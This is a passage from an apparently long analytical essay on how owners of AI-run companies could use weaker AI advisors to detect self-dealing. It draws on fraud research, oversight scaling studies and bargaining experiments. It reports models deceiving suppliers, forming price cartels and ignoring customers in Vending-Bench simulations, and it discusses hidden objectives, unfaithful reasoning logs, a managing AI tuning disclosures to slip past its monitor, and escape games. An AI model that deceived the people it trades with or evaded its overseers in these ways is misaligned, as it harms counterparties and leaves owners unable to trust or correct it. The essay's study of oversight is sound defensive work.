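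3. Check whether more goes missing where the family has less to lose. The economists used directors' shareholdings as a stand-in for the family's stake. Each extra percentage point raised a group company's response by about 0.03 rupees. The gap between the highest and lowest stakes in a group averaged 15 points, enough to account for 0.45 rupees.
4. Look for the missing money elsewhere in the group. An average group company gained 0.011 rupees for each rupee of good fortune in the rest of its group. With about 15 companies in a group, that accounts for roughly 61% of the missing profit.
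5. Check the direction. Good fortune at companies where the family had a small stake raised profits elsewhere in the group, while good fortune at companies where it had a large stake did not. The company with the largest family stake also seemed to gain more than the others (0.020 rupees against 0.012), but this difference was not statistically significant.

The fifth step helps to rule out an innocent explanation, that companies in a group insure one another so that the lucky help the unlucky, because insurance should not pay out in only one direction. Bertrand and colleagues also found that the money seemed to move through non-operating items in the accounts, such as write-offs, interest and one-off charges. They found no sign that companies were using the prices they charged one another to move it.

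The economists did this with about 18,600 yearly company reports from 1989 to 1999, which covered profits, industry, group membership and ownership. They had no inside information and could not trace shareholdings that ran through chains of companies, even after asking investment bankers and the groups themselves. An advisor with ordinary statistical skill could repeat the analysis. If one operator ran a dozen companies and profited more from some than from others, the owners' advisors could check whether good years at one company repeatedly showed up as profits at another.

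But the test would miss the overcharge in the worked example. It removes every constant difference between companies to isolate how they respond to good and bad years, so it would also remove the effect of a supplier taking the same $6 million every year. It also measures a tendency across many companies, while a judge would want evidence about one company.

Researchers dispute even whether Indian business groups tend to tunnel. In *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, Siegel and Choudhury (2010) reanalysed the Indian evidence, taking companies' strategies into account together with their governance. They concluded that the groups were quite well governed and were not tunnelling on average, and that they differed from independent companies because their business strategies were markedly different, with more investment in research and skills. The same shortfall can therefore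 be interpreted as theft or as strategy, and an advisor that finds one still has to judge what a loyal manager would have done.

### Who uncovers fraud, and how much stays hidden

Somebody usually has to come forward for a fraud to be revealed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who revealed 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. No type of detector accounted for more than 20% of the cases. Shareholder lawsuits and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, together accounted for only 10% of the frauds that outsiders revealed. In a 2007 draft, Dyck and colleagues put employees at 19%, industry regulators at 16% and the media at 14%.

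According to the draft, people with an official duty to find fraud found only 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, and slightly more than half afterwards. Dyck and colleagues found that access to information made people significantly more likely to blow the whistle, as did the prospect of a reward. Most employees who spoke up had little to gain and often lost by it, except where the law gave them a share of the money the government recovered.

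This is a problem for the owners of an AI-run company, which might have hardly any employees. They would lose people such as the accounts clerk who notices the same name on two contracts, and an advisor that did only the outside auditor's job would not replace them.

Known frauds are also a poor guide to the total. The same three economists used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, to estimate how many frauds go undetected. About a fifth of large US listed companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal they all had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers went through their accounts looking for the next Enron. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compares how often old frauds came to light at the former Andersen clients and at other companies.

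Let *f* be the share of companies committing fraud, which the economists assume was the same among Andersen's clients as elsewhere. Earlier research supports this, since it found Andersen no less rigorous than its rivals. Let *d* be the chance that an ordinary company's fraud comes to light, and *e* the chance under the heavy scrutiny that Andersen's clients faced. Frauds then surface at a rate of *f·d* among ordinary companies and *f·e* among Andersen's clients. Dividing one by the other eliminates the unknown *f*:

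*(f·d)/(f·e) = d/e*.

Since *e* cannot exceed 1, the true detection rate *d* cannot exceed this ratio. For example, if frauds surfaced at 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's, at most a third of frauds at ordinary companies would be detected.

The actual ratios ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed to 0.52 for cases where the SEC took action over the accounts. Dyck and colleagues settle on 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They estimate that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of all US listed shares each year. For a $1 billion company, that would be an average of $16 million a year, more than twice the overcharge in the worked example.

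These frauds consist mainly of misleading investors, and self-dealing is only one of the things a company might mislead them about. Nearly all such cases settle before a verdict, so the frauds are only alleged. Still, present arrangements miss about two thirds of cases, so an advisor does not have to be very good to improve on them.

### How AI managers have behaved in simulations

No such record exists for AI managers, so the best evidence on their conduct comes from simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

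The balances don't show how the models earned the money. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 invented rival quotes when it bargained with suppliers. In the version of the test with competing agents, it broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. At one point it recognised that fixing prices could violate US competition law, but it later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. In one of those six runs, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' emails carried no clear penalty.

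Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly to Opus 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper distributor and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. In other internal simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

The victims in these cases were suppliers, customers and competitors. The owner profited, at least until a regulator intervened, so this was not self-dealing. But the cases show that models will deceive the people they trade with when it is profitable, and an owner can't be sure that a model with other aims wouldn't deceive her too. TechRepublic rightly stresses that the setting was artificial. The models were told to make more money than their rivals, and every message they sent to management got the same automatic reply.

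An honest manager can also lose the owner money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports none of the deception or power-seeking that recent Claude models had shown, although the model still joined some price cartels. But Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors and fell for fraudulent suppliers, which the test includes on purpose. In such a fraud, an outsider takes the owner's money by deceiving the managing AI.

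Andon Labs could report all this because it could read everything the models wrote, including their reasoning. An owner's advisor with the same access could have exposed the invented quotes without great skill, just by comparing what the model told the supplier with the quotes in the model's inbox.

### Logs, weights and reruns

Access can therefore make up for much of the advisor's missing capability, though different kinds of access help with different kinds of extraction. Invoices, emails and ownership registers are usually enough for matching and comparing. Knowing why the managing AI chose an acquisition or a simulation helps the advisor judge it.

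Many current models reason in writing before they act. A log of this reasoning can let the advisor read about self-dealing instead of having to infer it from the company's decisions. If the managing AI wrote that it was overpaying for the rival to please its operator, the advisor would not have to value the rival. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, tested how well one model could detect another's misbehaviour. Monitors did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone, and most of the leading models tested were fairly, though not perfectly, easy to monitor. A weak monitor of a strong model also improved when it used more computing power, and it improved faster if it had the reasoning. This is encouraging for an owner who cannot afford an advisor as capable as the managing AI.

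The logs are not always complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints about the answers into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint admitted it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old, and the hints were often so easy to use that the models had no need to reason about them. A complicated fraud would take more planning, which is harder to do without writing anything down. OpenAI researchers also found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it. So owners should ask how the developer trained the managing AI before they rely on its logs. They should also make sure they get the original reasoning, since some developers show customers only a summary.

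An advisor with access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, can search more deeply. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of this access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders would reward, even where users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. This resembles a manager that pursues a metric that makes it look good. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth team, which could only put questions to the model, did not find it.

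The experiment involved only four teams and one model, so it cannot show how much of the success came from access to the weights rather than the training data. The investigators were also specialists who knew they were looking for something. Weights are an AI developer's most valuable property, so few developers would give them to a shareholder's advisor, and a company that rents its managing AI does not have them to give. An independent inspector working on the developer's premises seems more realistic, and could report to many owners at once.

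Owners could also ask for the right to rerun decisions, which nobody has been able to do with a human manager. The advisor would give the managing AI the same purchasing decision again with the suppliers' names swapped. Suppose the favoured supplier won 70 of 100 reruns under its own name and 50 of 100 under another. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The advisor could learn that the name mattered without understanding the contract. A good reputation could explain the result as well as self-dealing could, so the advisor would have to check whether the supplier had earned one.

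To rerun a decision accurately, the company would have to keep the exact version of the model and all the input it had when it decided, which could include months of messages. A capable managing AI might also recognize the rerun as a test and behave well because of that.

### What shareholders can demand

Few owners have a legal right to see more than some of the records. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 220 of the corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must first show a credible basis for suspecting it. The standard of proof is low, but disagreeing with a business decision does not meet it. An advisor can help before it has inside access by finding enough evidence in public documents to justify a request.

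Shareholders' right to inspect company records used to be broader. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court held that an investor in the software company Palantir could obtain emails because the company had conducted the relevant business informally. In March 2025 the state passed Senate Bill 21, which limited "books and records" to a list of mostly formal documents, including minutes, materials that the board received for its decisions, recent annual accounts, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The shareholder must describe the purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. If the company never kept minutes or certain other core documents, a court can order the nearest equivalent. To get any other record, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential.

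The list does not include reasoning logs, weights or reruns. It also leaves out ordinary invoices, so the owner in the worked example might not get the documents that would prove the overcharge. She would have a better chance if the board had seen the supply contract before approving it.

The same law made it easier for a controlling shareholder to protect a deal with the company from challenge, for example by having a committee of disinterested directors approve it. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld this part of the law in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. Delaware therefore relies more on directors to stop tunnelling, while shareholders see less of what the directors did. Investors can still negotiate wider access by contract if they have enough bargaining power. Someone with 50 shares does not, but a venture fund buying a fifth of a young company could insist on seeing the managing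 AI's logs.

### What the board and the public are told

Much depends on what reaches the board, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) gives owners reason to worry about it. In the paper's model, a human chief executive finds a possible deal and has to assess it. If she cannot do this alone, she can get help from the board. But asking suggests that she is not very good at her job and makes the board more likely to replace her. Shareholders who want her to ask must therefore choose a board friendly enough to sometimes keep her on even when a better replacement is available.

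Now she gets an AI advisor, which she can consult privately and at almost no cost. Ferreira and Li use *κ* for the probability that the AI can solve a problem that has defeated her. If she tries the AI first, the board hears of only *100·(1 − κ)* of every 100 problems she would once have taken to it. That is 64 problems when *κ* is 0.36 and 19 when *κ* is 0.81. To keep her talking to the board at all, shareholders have to make it even friendlier, so it monitors her less and she becomes harder to remove. Her pay falls by enough to cancel the benefit of the safer job.

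In a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira gives the example of an acquisition. A chief executive who once relied on directors' experience to think through the risks can now get scenarios and comparisons from an AI. The directors lose the chance to advise her, and they see less of how she reached the decision. In Delaware, a shareholder would presumably have fewer board papers to inspect afterwards.

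Giving the board its own AI helps, but Ferreira and Li find that monitoring still declines if AI benefits the chief executive and the board in similar ways. To reverse the decline, AI would have to improve directors' abilities considerably more than the chief executive's. Ferreira thinks this is unlikely because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

The result follows from the model's assumptions, including a chief executive who fears dismissal and a board that both advises and judges her. Nobody has yet tested it on real boards. A managing AI that did not mind being replaced would not have that reason to keep quiet. Owners could also separate advising from monitoring. An advisor that only monitored, and got its information directly from the company's systems, would not depend on the manager's willingness to ask for help.

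An advisor without such access has to rely on what the company publishes, and companies already write with machines in mind. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Sean Cao and colleagues used automated downloads of filings from the SEC's website to estimate how many of a company's readers were machines. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and changed their wording. In 2011 two economists published a list of words that count as negative in financial documents, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then cut back on those words more than on words that only an older, general-purpose list treated as negative.

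Those companies were fooling software that counted words, and a modern advisor would be harder to fool that way. But a managing AI could test thousands of drafts on a copy of the advisor's model and publish the one that raised the least suspicion. Tailoring a supplier's invoice or a bank statement like this would be much harder, because other people keep copies of those.

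## How detection changes as the capability gap widens

An advisor will presumably catch less as the managing AI pulls further ahead of it. An owner needs to know how much less, because an advisor that loses a tenth of its detection rate is still useful, while one that loses nine tenths may not be worth paying for. Researchers use the term *weak-to-strong oversight* for a less capable AI system supervising a more capable one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues made probably the most direct attempt to measure how this kind of oversight fails. They set AI models against each other in games where one side has to catch or stop the other, and estimated how often a weaker overseer would win.

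### Rating both sides

Engels and colleagues borrowed the *Elo score* from chess. It is a rating of skill in which the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. They gave every model two scores in each game, *E_G* for its play as the overseer and *E_H* for its play as the opponent, because a model can be a good liar and a poor detective. The overseer's chance of winning is

*1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))*.

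The overseer wins half the time if the two scores are equal, 36% of the time if the opponent is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points, and 9% at 400. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the overseer by ten.

By the earlier deterrence condition, the owners would need a penalty of at least the manager's gain, *g*, multiplied by the odds against catching the overcharge. If winning the game meant catching the overcharge and getting the money back, this minimum would be *g·10^(gap/400)*.

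| Gap at the task, in Elo points | Overseer's chance of winning | Penalty needed to deter a $6 million overcharge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $6 million |
| 100 | 36% | $10.7 million |
| 200 | 24% | $19 million |
| 400 | 9% | $60 million |

An owner choosing an advisor is more likely to know its general rating than its skill at catching overcharges. For general capability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They expected task skill to depend on general capability *g* in three stages:

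- Below some level *g1*, the model cannot play the game at all, and a slightly smarter model does no better.
- Between *g1* and *g2*, task skill rises in a straight line, by *α* points for each point of general capability.
- Above *g2*, the model has mastered the task and extra intelligence adds nothing. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are otherwise.

The first test used a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Models wrote programs that played each other. Scores were flat among the weakest models, rose among more capable ones, and levelled off once models had found the perfect strategy.

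The upper plateau helps owners. Checking suppliers against a register of company owners is probably a task of this kind, since a much smarter managing AI cannot change what the register contains. On the sloping part, the advisor's chances depend heavily on the slope, *α*. If both sides start level and have the same slope, a slope of 0.5 turns a general gap of 400 points into a task gap of 200, and the advisor wins 24% of the time. With a slope of 2, the task gap is 800 points and the advisor wins about 1% of the time.

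### Four games

Engels and colleagues then estimated the slopes in four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to vote out a culprit hidden among them. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the right answer. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a model playing an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a second model tries to contain it and a third narrates.

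| Game | Who gained more from added capability | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The overseer, though both sides gained | 13.5% |
| Debate | The overseer; the debaters hardly gained | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The model hiding the flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer; its opponent hardly gained | 9.4% |

In three of the four games, the overseer would do better if both models' general capability improved by the same amount. For an owner whose advisor always trails the company's AI by the same amount, the gap might therefore matter less as AI improves.

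Backdoor Code is the worrying exception, because smarter models were more often able to write a program that still worked with the flaw in it. Once they had done so, overseers caught them as often as they caught weaker models. If business schemes are similar, a very capable managing AI would be dangerous mainly because it could carry out schemes that a weaker one would bungle.

The success rates in the table are low, even though they assume the best possible number of oversight steps, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. An owner with a single advisor could at most equal these rates. The 51.7% for Debate is only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking a side at random.

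Nobody has observed these rates at a gap of 400 points. The weakest model in the experiments, Llama 3.2 3B, had an Arena score of 1,103, and the strongest, a version of ChatGPT-4o, had 1,377, a range of 274 points. The figures for a 400-point gap come from extending the fitted lines beyond that range, on the assumption that neither side reaches its upper plateau.

The games were simple. The models deceived because they were following instructions, whereas a managing AI might have aims it acquired in training. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, the narrating model used the same scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12% of the transcripts, so the stories may have been less varied than their number suggests. The choice of questions also affected the results in Debate, and on one of the four question sets neither side improved much with capability.

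All the models date from early 2025 or before and are far behind current ones. No one appears to have directly replicated the experiments with models from 2026. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) cites the fall in oversight success as an earlier finding. The direction of the effect is plausible, but part of the effect is built into the Elo formula, which guarantees that the overseer's chances fall as the gap in task skill grows. The experiments tested how general capability translates into task skill, and other researchers have found a looser connection between the two.

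### Clever models that make poor detectives

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce the game Mafia to four players and one decisive conversation. A detective who knows who the culprit is accuses him, the culprit denies it, and a villager who doesn't know has to decide whom to believe. A dispute in an AI-run company might look similar, with the advisor as the detective, the managing AI as the culprit and a company director as the villager.

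After 14,000 games among ten models, Costa and Vicente found that a short formula predicted the culprit's chance of winning, *p*, fairly well:

*log(p/(1 − p)) = v·(m − d)*.

Here *m* is the culprit's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If *v* is zero, the villager votes at random and a better detective doesn't help. If *v* is 1 and the culprit is one point better than the detective, the culprit wins 73% of the time. Doubling *v* raises that to 88%, because the villager is then swayed more by whoever argues better. So a director who pays closer attention helps the owner only if the owner's advisor argues better than the managing AI.

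General capability was a poor predictor of which models did well. As the villager, the small and cheap Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4, then a frontier model, did so 50.6% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. In 69.9% of its games as the detective, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role. An advisor that similarly found an overcharge but didn't mention it would be of little use to the owner.

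Later work on other tasks has produced similar surprises. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) compared ten models as auditors and found that reliability did not rise with size, and that the best planner was the worst auditor. *SocialGym* (2026) calculated separate Elo scores for each type of game. Games with hidden roles reproduced the overall ranking, which fits what Engels and colleagues found in Mafia, but two economic games did not. In those, GPT-5-mini stood apart, the other nine models were within 64 points of each other, and the smallest model came second. A 64-point gap gives the weaker player a 41% chance of winning.

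Equal general capability also doesn't guarantee that an advisor can detect lies as well as the managing AI can tell them. *WOLF* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models, including GPT-4, lied convincingly but were bad at noticing lies. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) found that an automated detector identified the culprits less accurately in 35 games of Mafia among GPT-4o agents than in 28 games among people. If newer models have the same imbalance, an advisor built on the same model as the managing AI could be at a disadvantage.

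Some of the shortfall comes from not knowing what to look for. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, asked nine models to spot cases where an assistant had given a user somebody else's personal data. In the easiest version, the answer was plainly the wrong kind of data, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, and a 20-line program could catch every case. The models averaged 60.9%, when guessing would have scored 50%. The more capable models were not detectably better, though nine models are too few to reveal anything but a strong relationship. When Xu told the models to check whether the value suited the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

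Xu also builds on a classical result that limits every advisor, however capable. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of two figures, an advisor's detection rate and the share of honest cases that it correctly clears. For an advisor that sees a single record, it cannot exceed

*½ + ½·TV*,

where *TV*, the total variation distance, is 0 if honest and dishonest records look exactly alike and 1 if they never overlap. Take the 3% overcharge again, with honest prices that vary by about 10% in a bell curve. For one invoice, *TV* is about 0.12, so the best conceivable advisor would score 56%. For the average of 100 invoices, *TV* is about 0.87 and the limit is 93%. The capability gap starts to matter when the records contain enough evidence for a good advisor to use and a poor one to waste.

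An owner would therefore do better to test an advisor on its intended job than to trust a general ranking. Suitable tests are only beginning to appear. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) uses cases from enforcement actions to test whether models can detect fraud in misleading but plausible company disclosures, and describes this ability as underexplored.

### When unequal agents bargain

Bargaining provides another kind of evidence, because we can measure the cost of a weaker model in dollars. In *Project Deal*, the office marketplace described earlier, people represented by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse prices than people represented by Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, twice with a mix of the two models and twice with Opus representing everybody. One of the all-Opus runs was the real one, and people exchanged the goods afterward.

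The people, their belongings and their instructions were the same in every run, so Anthropic could compare what the same item sold for under different models. Both sellers and buyers got better prices with Opus, and the advantage was statistically significant for each group. Opus sold one employee's broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

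The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus, but these pairs did not necessarily trade the same things. Anthropic also warns that its estimates might overstate the price effect if Opus was better at finding opportunities, because the agents chose which deals to make.

The finding that users didn't notice their disadvantage is also tentative. The 28 people who had used both models slightly preferred Opus. That could easily be chance, but the sample may also be too small to detect a real preference.

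Telling a weak model to be tough may not make up for its weakness. When some of Anthropic's employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively, it made no significant difference to whether their goods sold or what they paid when buying. Their agents did sell at higher prices, but almost entirely because those employees had asked for more in the first place.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and houses, using real retail prices. In deals that every pairing completed, weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from another copy of itself. Weaker sellers did much worse, taking in 9.5% less on average when they faced DeepSeek-R1, and 14% less in the worst case. The seller's model generally mattered more than the buyer's. With a GPT-3.5 seller, the choice of buyer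 changed the average discount by 2.6 percentage points, while with a GPT-3.5 buyer, the choice of seller changed it by 14.9.

Some of the weak models' losses came from plain blunders. Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price. A later study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), suggests that better models largely stop making such mistakes. In its 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract, older, cheaper models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, mid-range models in 0.6% and flagship models in none. A spreadsheet could have caught these errors, so an owner can protect a cheap model from them at almost no cost.

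When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini and kept the same seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. But when they matched flagship models from different developers, Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27% as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48%. A less capable model from one developer might bargain better than a more capable one from another.

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the number in the instructions that set how much each agent minded delay accounted for 90% of the variation in shares. Anthropic's users had changed their agents' manner, whereas Liang and Xu changed how much their agents stood to lose from delay, which may be why instructions mattered so much more in their experiment than in Anthropic's. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that most models ignored how strong their negotiating position was and conceded more when they held the advantage.

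Bargaining is only a partial guide to auditing. A negotiator knows that it has an opponent, sees every offer and can refuse a bad one. An advisor reads the records of deals that somebody else made, doesn't know whether anything is wrong with them, and may never find out what it missed. A slightly worse negotiator usually gets a slightly worse price, but an advisor either flags a contract or lets it through, so missing a bad one costs the owner everything the scheme takes.

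In other ways the advisor has the easier job. It can spend a week on one contract, get rival quotes and check the managing AI's account against the bank's records. The advisor's job is most like bargaining when it has to question the managing AI and judge its answers. The price differences in these experiments therefore suggest that capability matters when two systems deal with each other directly, but they cannot be converted into detection rates.

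### Twelve quarters of checks

A low chance of detection becomes more useful if the advisor gets many attempts. Suppose it has a 10% chance of catching the supplier's overcharge in any quarter. The chance that it misses the overcharge 12 times in a row is 0.9¹², or 28%, so it has a 72% chance of catching it within three years. On average, detection would take ten quarters, by which time the supplier would have collected $15 million. An advisor with a 50% chance would take two quarters on average and limit the loss to $3 million.

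This assumes that the quarterly checks are independent. An advisor that missed the overcharge in January because it did not know what freight should cost will probably miss it in April for the same reason. If a 10% detection rate means that the advisor can recognize only one scheme in ten, its chance of catching this one will still be about 10% after three years, and the owner will probably have received twelve reports that found nothing wrong.

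Most advisors would presumably fall somewhere in between. One might never be able to see half of all schemes but have a 20% chance each quarter of catching each of the others. Its detection rate would be 10% in the first quarter, as before, but only 47% over three years. The owner could not tell these three advisors apart from their first-quarter results.

In Xu's experiments, a monitor repeated the same request several times and compared the part of the answer where it expected a leak. Its accuracy was 88.4% with two repetitions and 99.8% with eight. But this kind of comparison caught only 1.4% of leaks in other parts of the answer, and more repetitions would not have helped. An owner therefore gains more from changing what the advisor checks each quarter than from repeating the same check.

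When a single failure can't be reversed, each new attempt makes it more likely that the owners will eventually suffer one. Engels and colleagues make this point about losing control of AI systems. If oversight fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it has never failed after *n* occasions is *(1 − p)^n*. Suppose a managing AI tried every quarter to transfer the company's main patents to an ally in a country whose courts would not return them. With an advisor that stopped 90% of these attempts, the owners would have only a 28% chance of keeping the patents for three years. Requiring the owners' signature for such transfers would reduce how often the advisor had to be right.

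### How many flags are real

Nearly all transactions are honest, and an owner's advisor has to clear those as well as catch the dishonest ones. The games leave out this large part of the work. Under the rules of Backdoor Code, for example, an overseer that condemned every program would never lose.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 purchases a year and 20 of them are tainted. An advisor with a 50% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 10 of the tainted purchases and about 100 of the 9,980 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be real. Perfect detection would raise this to just 17%. If the advisor still caught half the tainted purchases but had a false alarm rate of 0.1%, half of its flags would be real.

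Extra capability can reduce false alarms even when it doesn't improve detection, so an owner who compares advisors only by detection rate can miss a large difference between them. *AuditCopilot* (2025) compared several methods on an artificial ledger of 5,000 entries, 50 of them anomalous. Traditional rule-based tests caught all 50 but also flagged 942 ordinary entries, so about 5% of their flags were real. Gemma 2B, a very small language model, caught 49 and raised 685 false alarms. The somewhat larger Gemma 7B caught all 50 with only 68 false alarms, so 42% of its flags were real.

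These anomalies were much more common than extraction is likely to be, and no clever opponent had tried to disguise them. At Gemma 7B's false alarm rate of about 1.4%, a company with 20 tainted purchases among 10,000 a year would get around 137 false alarms. Even if the model caught all 20, only 13% of its flags would be real.

A wider capability gap forces the owner to accept more missed cases, more false alarms or both. An advisor might give each purchase a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold. If the scores of honest purchases follow a bell curve, and those of tainted purchases follow the same curve with an average 2.3 standard deviations higher, the advisor can catch 50% of tainted purchases while flagging 1% of honest ones, as in the example. If a more capable managing AI makes tainted purchases look more normal and shrinks that difference to one standard deviation, the same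 threshold catches 9% of them. Lowering the threshold to catch half of them again would flag 16% of honest purchases, or nearly 1,600 a year.

Checking flags may still be worth the cost despite the false alarms. If the $200 million of inputs came in 20 orders of $10 million each, a 3% overcharge would cost the owners $300,000 per order. Checking 110 flags at $1,000 each would cost $110,000 and uncover $3 million of overcharging. Checking 1,600 flags would cost $1.6 million, which is still less than the overcharging uncovered, provided somebody examined them all carefully.

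People might not read every report they are sent. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who tires as flags pile up and starts approving things without reading them. In this model, sending the reviewer everything lets more harm through than sending a well-chosen selection. The result depends on the assumption that the reviewer tires, and the paper has no data on real reviewers. But an investor with a day job would probably not read 1,600 reports about purchase orders.

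She could ask a second AI system to review the flags, but it may trust an accusation simply because somebody has made it. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested an AI auditor that received reports from other AI agents and had been told there might be no fault to find. When an agent had raised a false alarm about sound work, the auditor blamed somebody in 62.6% of cases. When the work really was defective, it did so in only 40.4%. A second reviewer like this would confirm many of the advisor's mistakes, so the owner would need one that checked the flags against the invoices.

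## How a weaker advisor can check a stronger manager

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute to check, and a child can check it. Some of a managing AI's decisions are like this, so a weaker advisor can check them even if it couldn't have made them.

### When checking is easier than doing

Suppose the managing AI of the invented company pays the favoured supplier $10.3 million for an order of components. To buy components well, the manager has to find suppliers, judge their reliability and bargain over terms, but the advisor can check the price by asking four other suppliers for sealed bids on the same specification. If they bid between $9.9 million and $10.1 million, the advisor knows the price is high. The rival suppliers do the difficult part, which is working out what the components cost to make.

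An advisor weaker than the managing AI can still insist on two rules for bidding. The bids have to stay sealed, because a managing AI that saw them could tell its ally what price to undercut. The managing AI also should not write the specification alone, because it could require a feature that only its ally offers.

A ten-year strategy is much harder to check because, as with the purchase of a rival company, there is no comparable price. Suppose the managing AI wants to spend $100 million on entering a new market and expects losses for six years and profits afterwards. The advisor can check the arithmetic and look up the wages and rents. But the plan's value depends on what customers and competitors will do. The advisor can't find that out by collecting sealed bids, so it would need to be a good strategist itself.

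Experiments suggest that language models find it easier to check an answer than to produce one, at least in programming and logic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested models that solved 60–74% of problems on their own. The same models correctly judged whether a proposed answer was right 76–91% of the time. A model that approved every answer would have scored about the same as its solving rate, so the models were doing some real checking. However, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which models often failed to refute subtly wrong programs, even for problems they could solve themselves. A managing AI that is hiding something is likely to produce subtle errors like these.

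### Questions the manager cannot predict

An advisor can also test claims that it does not understand. Suppose the managing AI says that the favoured supplier's parts are noticeably better than a rival's. The advisor can test this without knowing what makes a good part. It takes one part from each supplier, removes the labels, flips a coin in private to choose one, and asks the managing AI which supplier made it. If the parts are the same, the managing AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

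Computer scientists call this kind of test an *interactive proof*. A verifier with little computing power asks a much more powerful prover questions that the prover cannot predict. The best-known result, from around 1990, is that such a verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe.

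Ordinary spot checks use the same idea. Suppose the managing AI submits a list of 10,000 delivery times before it learns which ones the advisor will confirm with the carriers. If 1% of them are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Being cleverer does not help the managing AI choose which entries to falsify, because it cannot know which ones the advisor will check. But it can lower its risk of being caught by falsifying fewer. If only five entries are false, the same 300 checks have about a 14% chance of finding one.

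These tests settle narrow questions. The managing AI might pass the parts test by recognizing a distinctive scratch on one supplier's parts, and even a real difference in quality might not be worth 3%. The strongest theoretical results apply to problems that can be stated exactly in mathematics, and whether a contract is good for the owners can't be stated that way.

### Debate before a weaker judge

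In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions that need human judgement. In *debate*, two strong AI systems argue before a weaker judge, which may be a person or another AI:

1. One system gives an answer and defends it.
2. The other argues that the answer is wrong.
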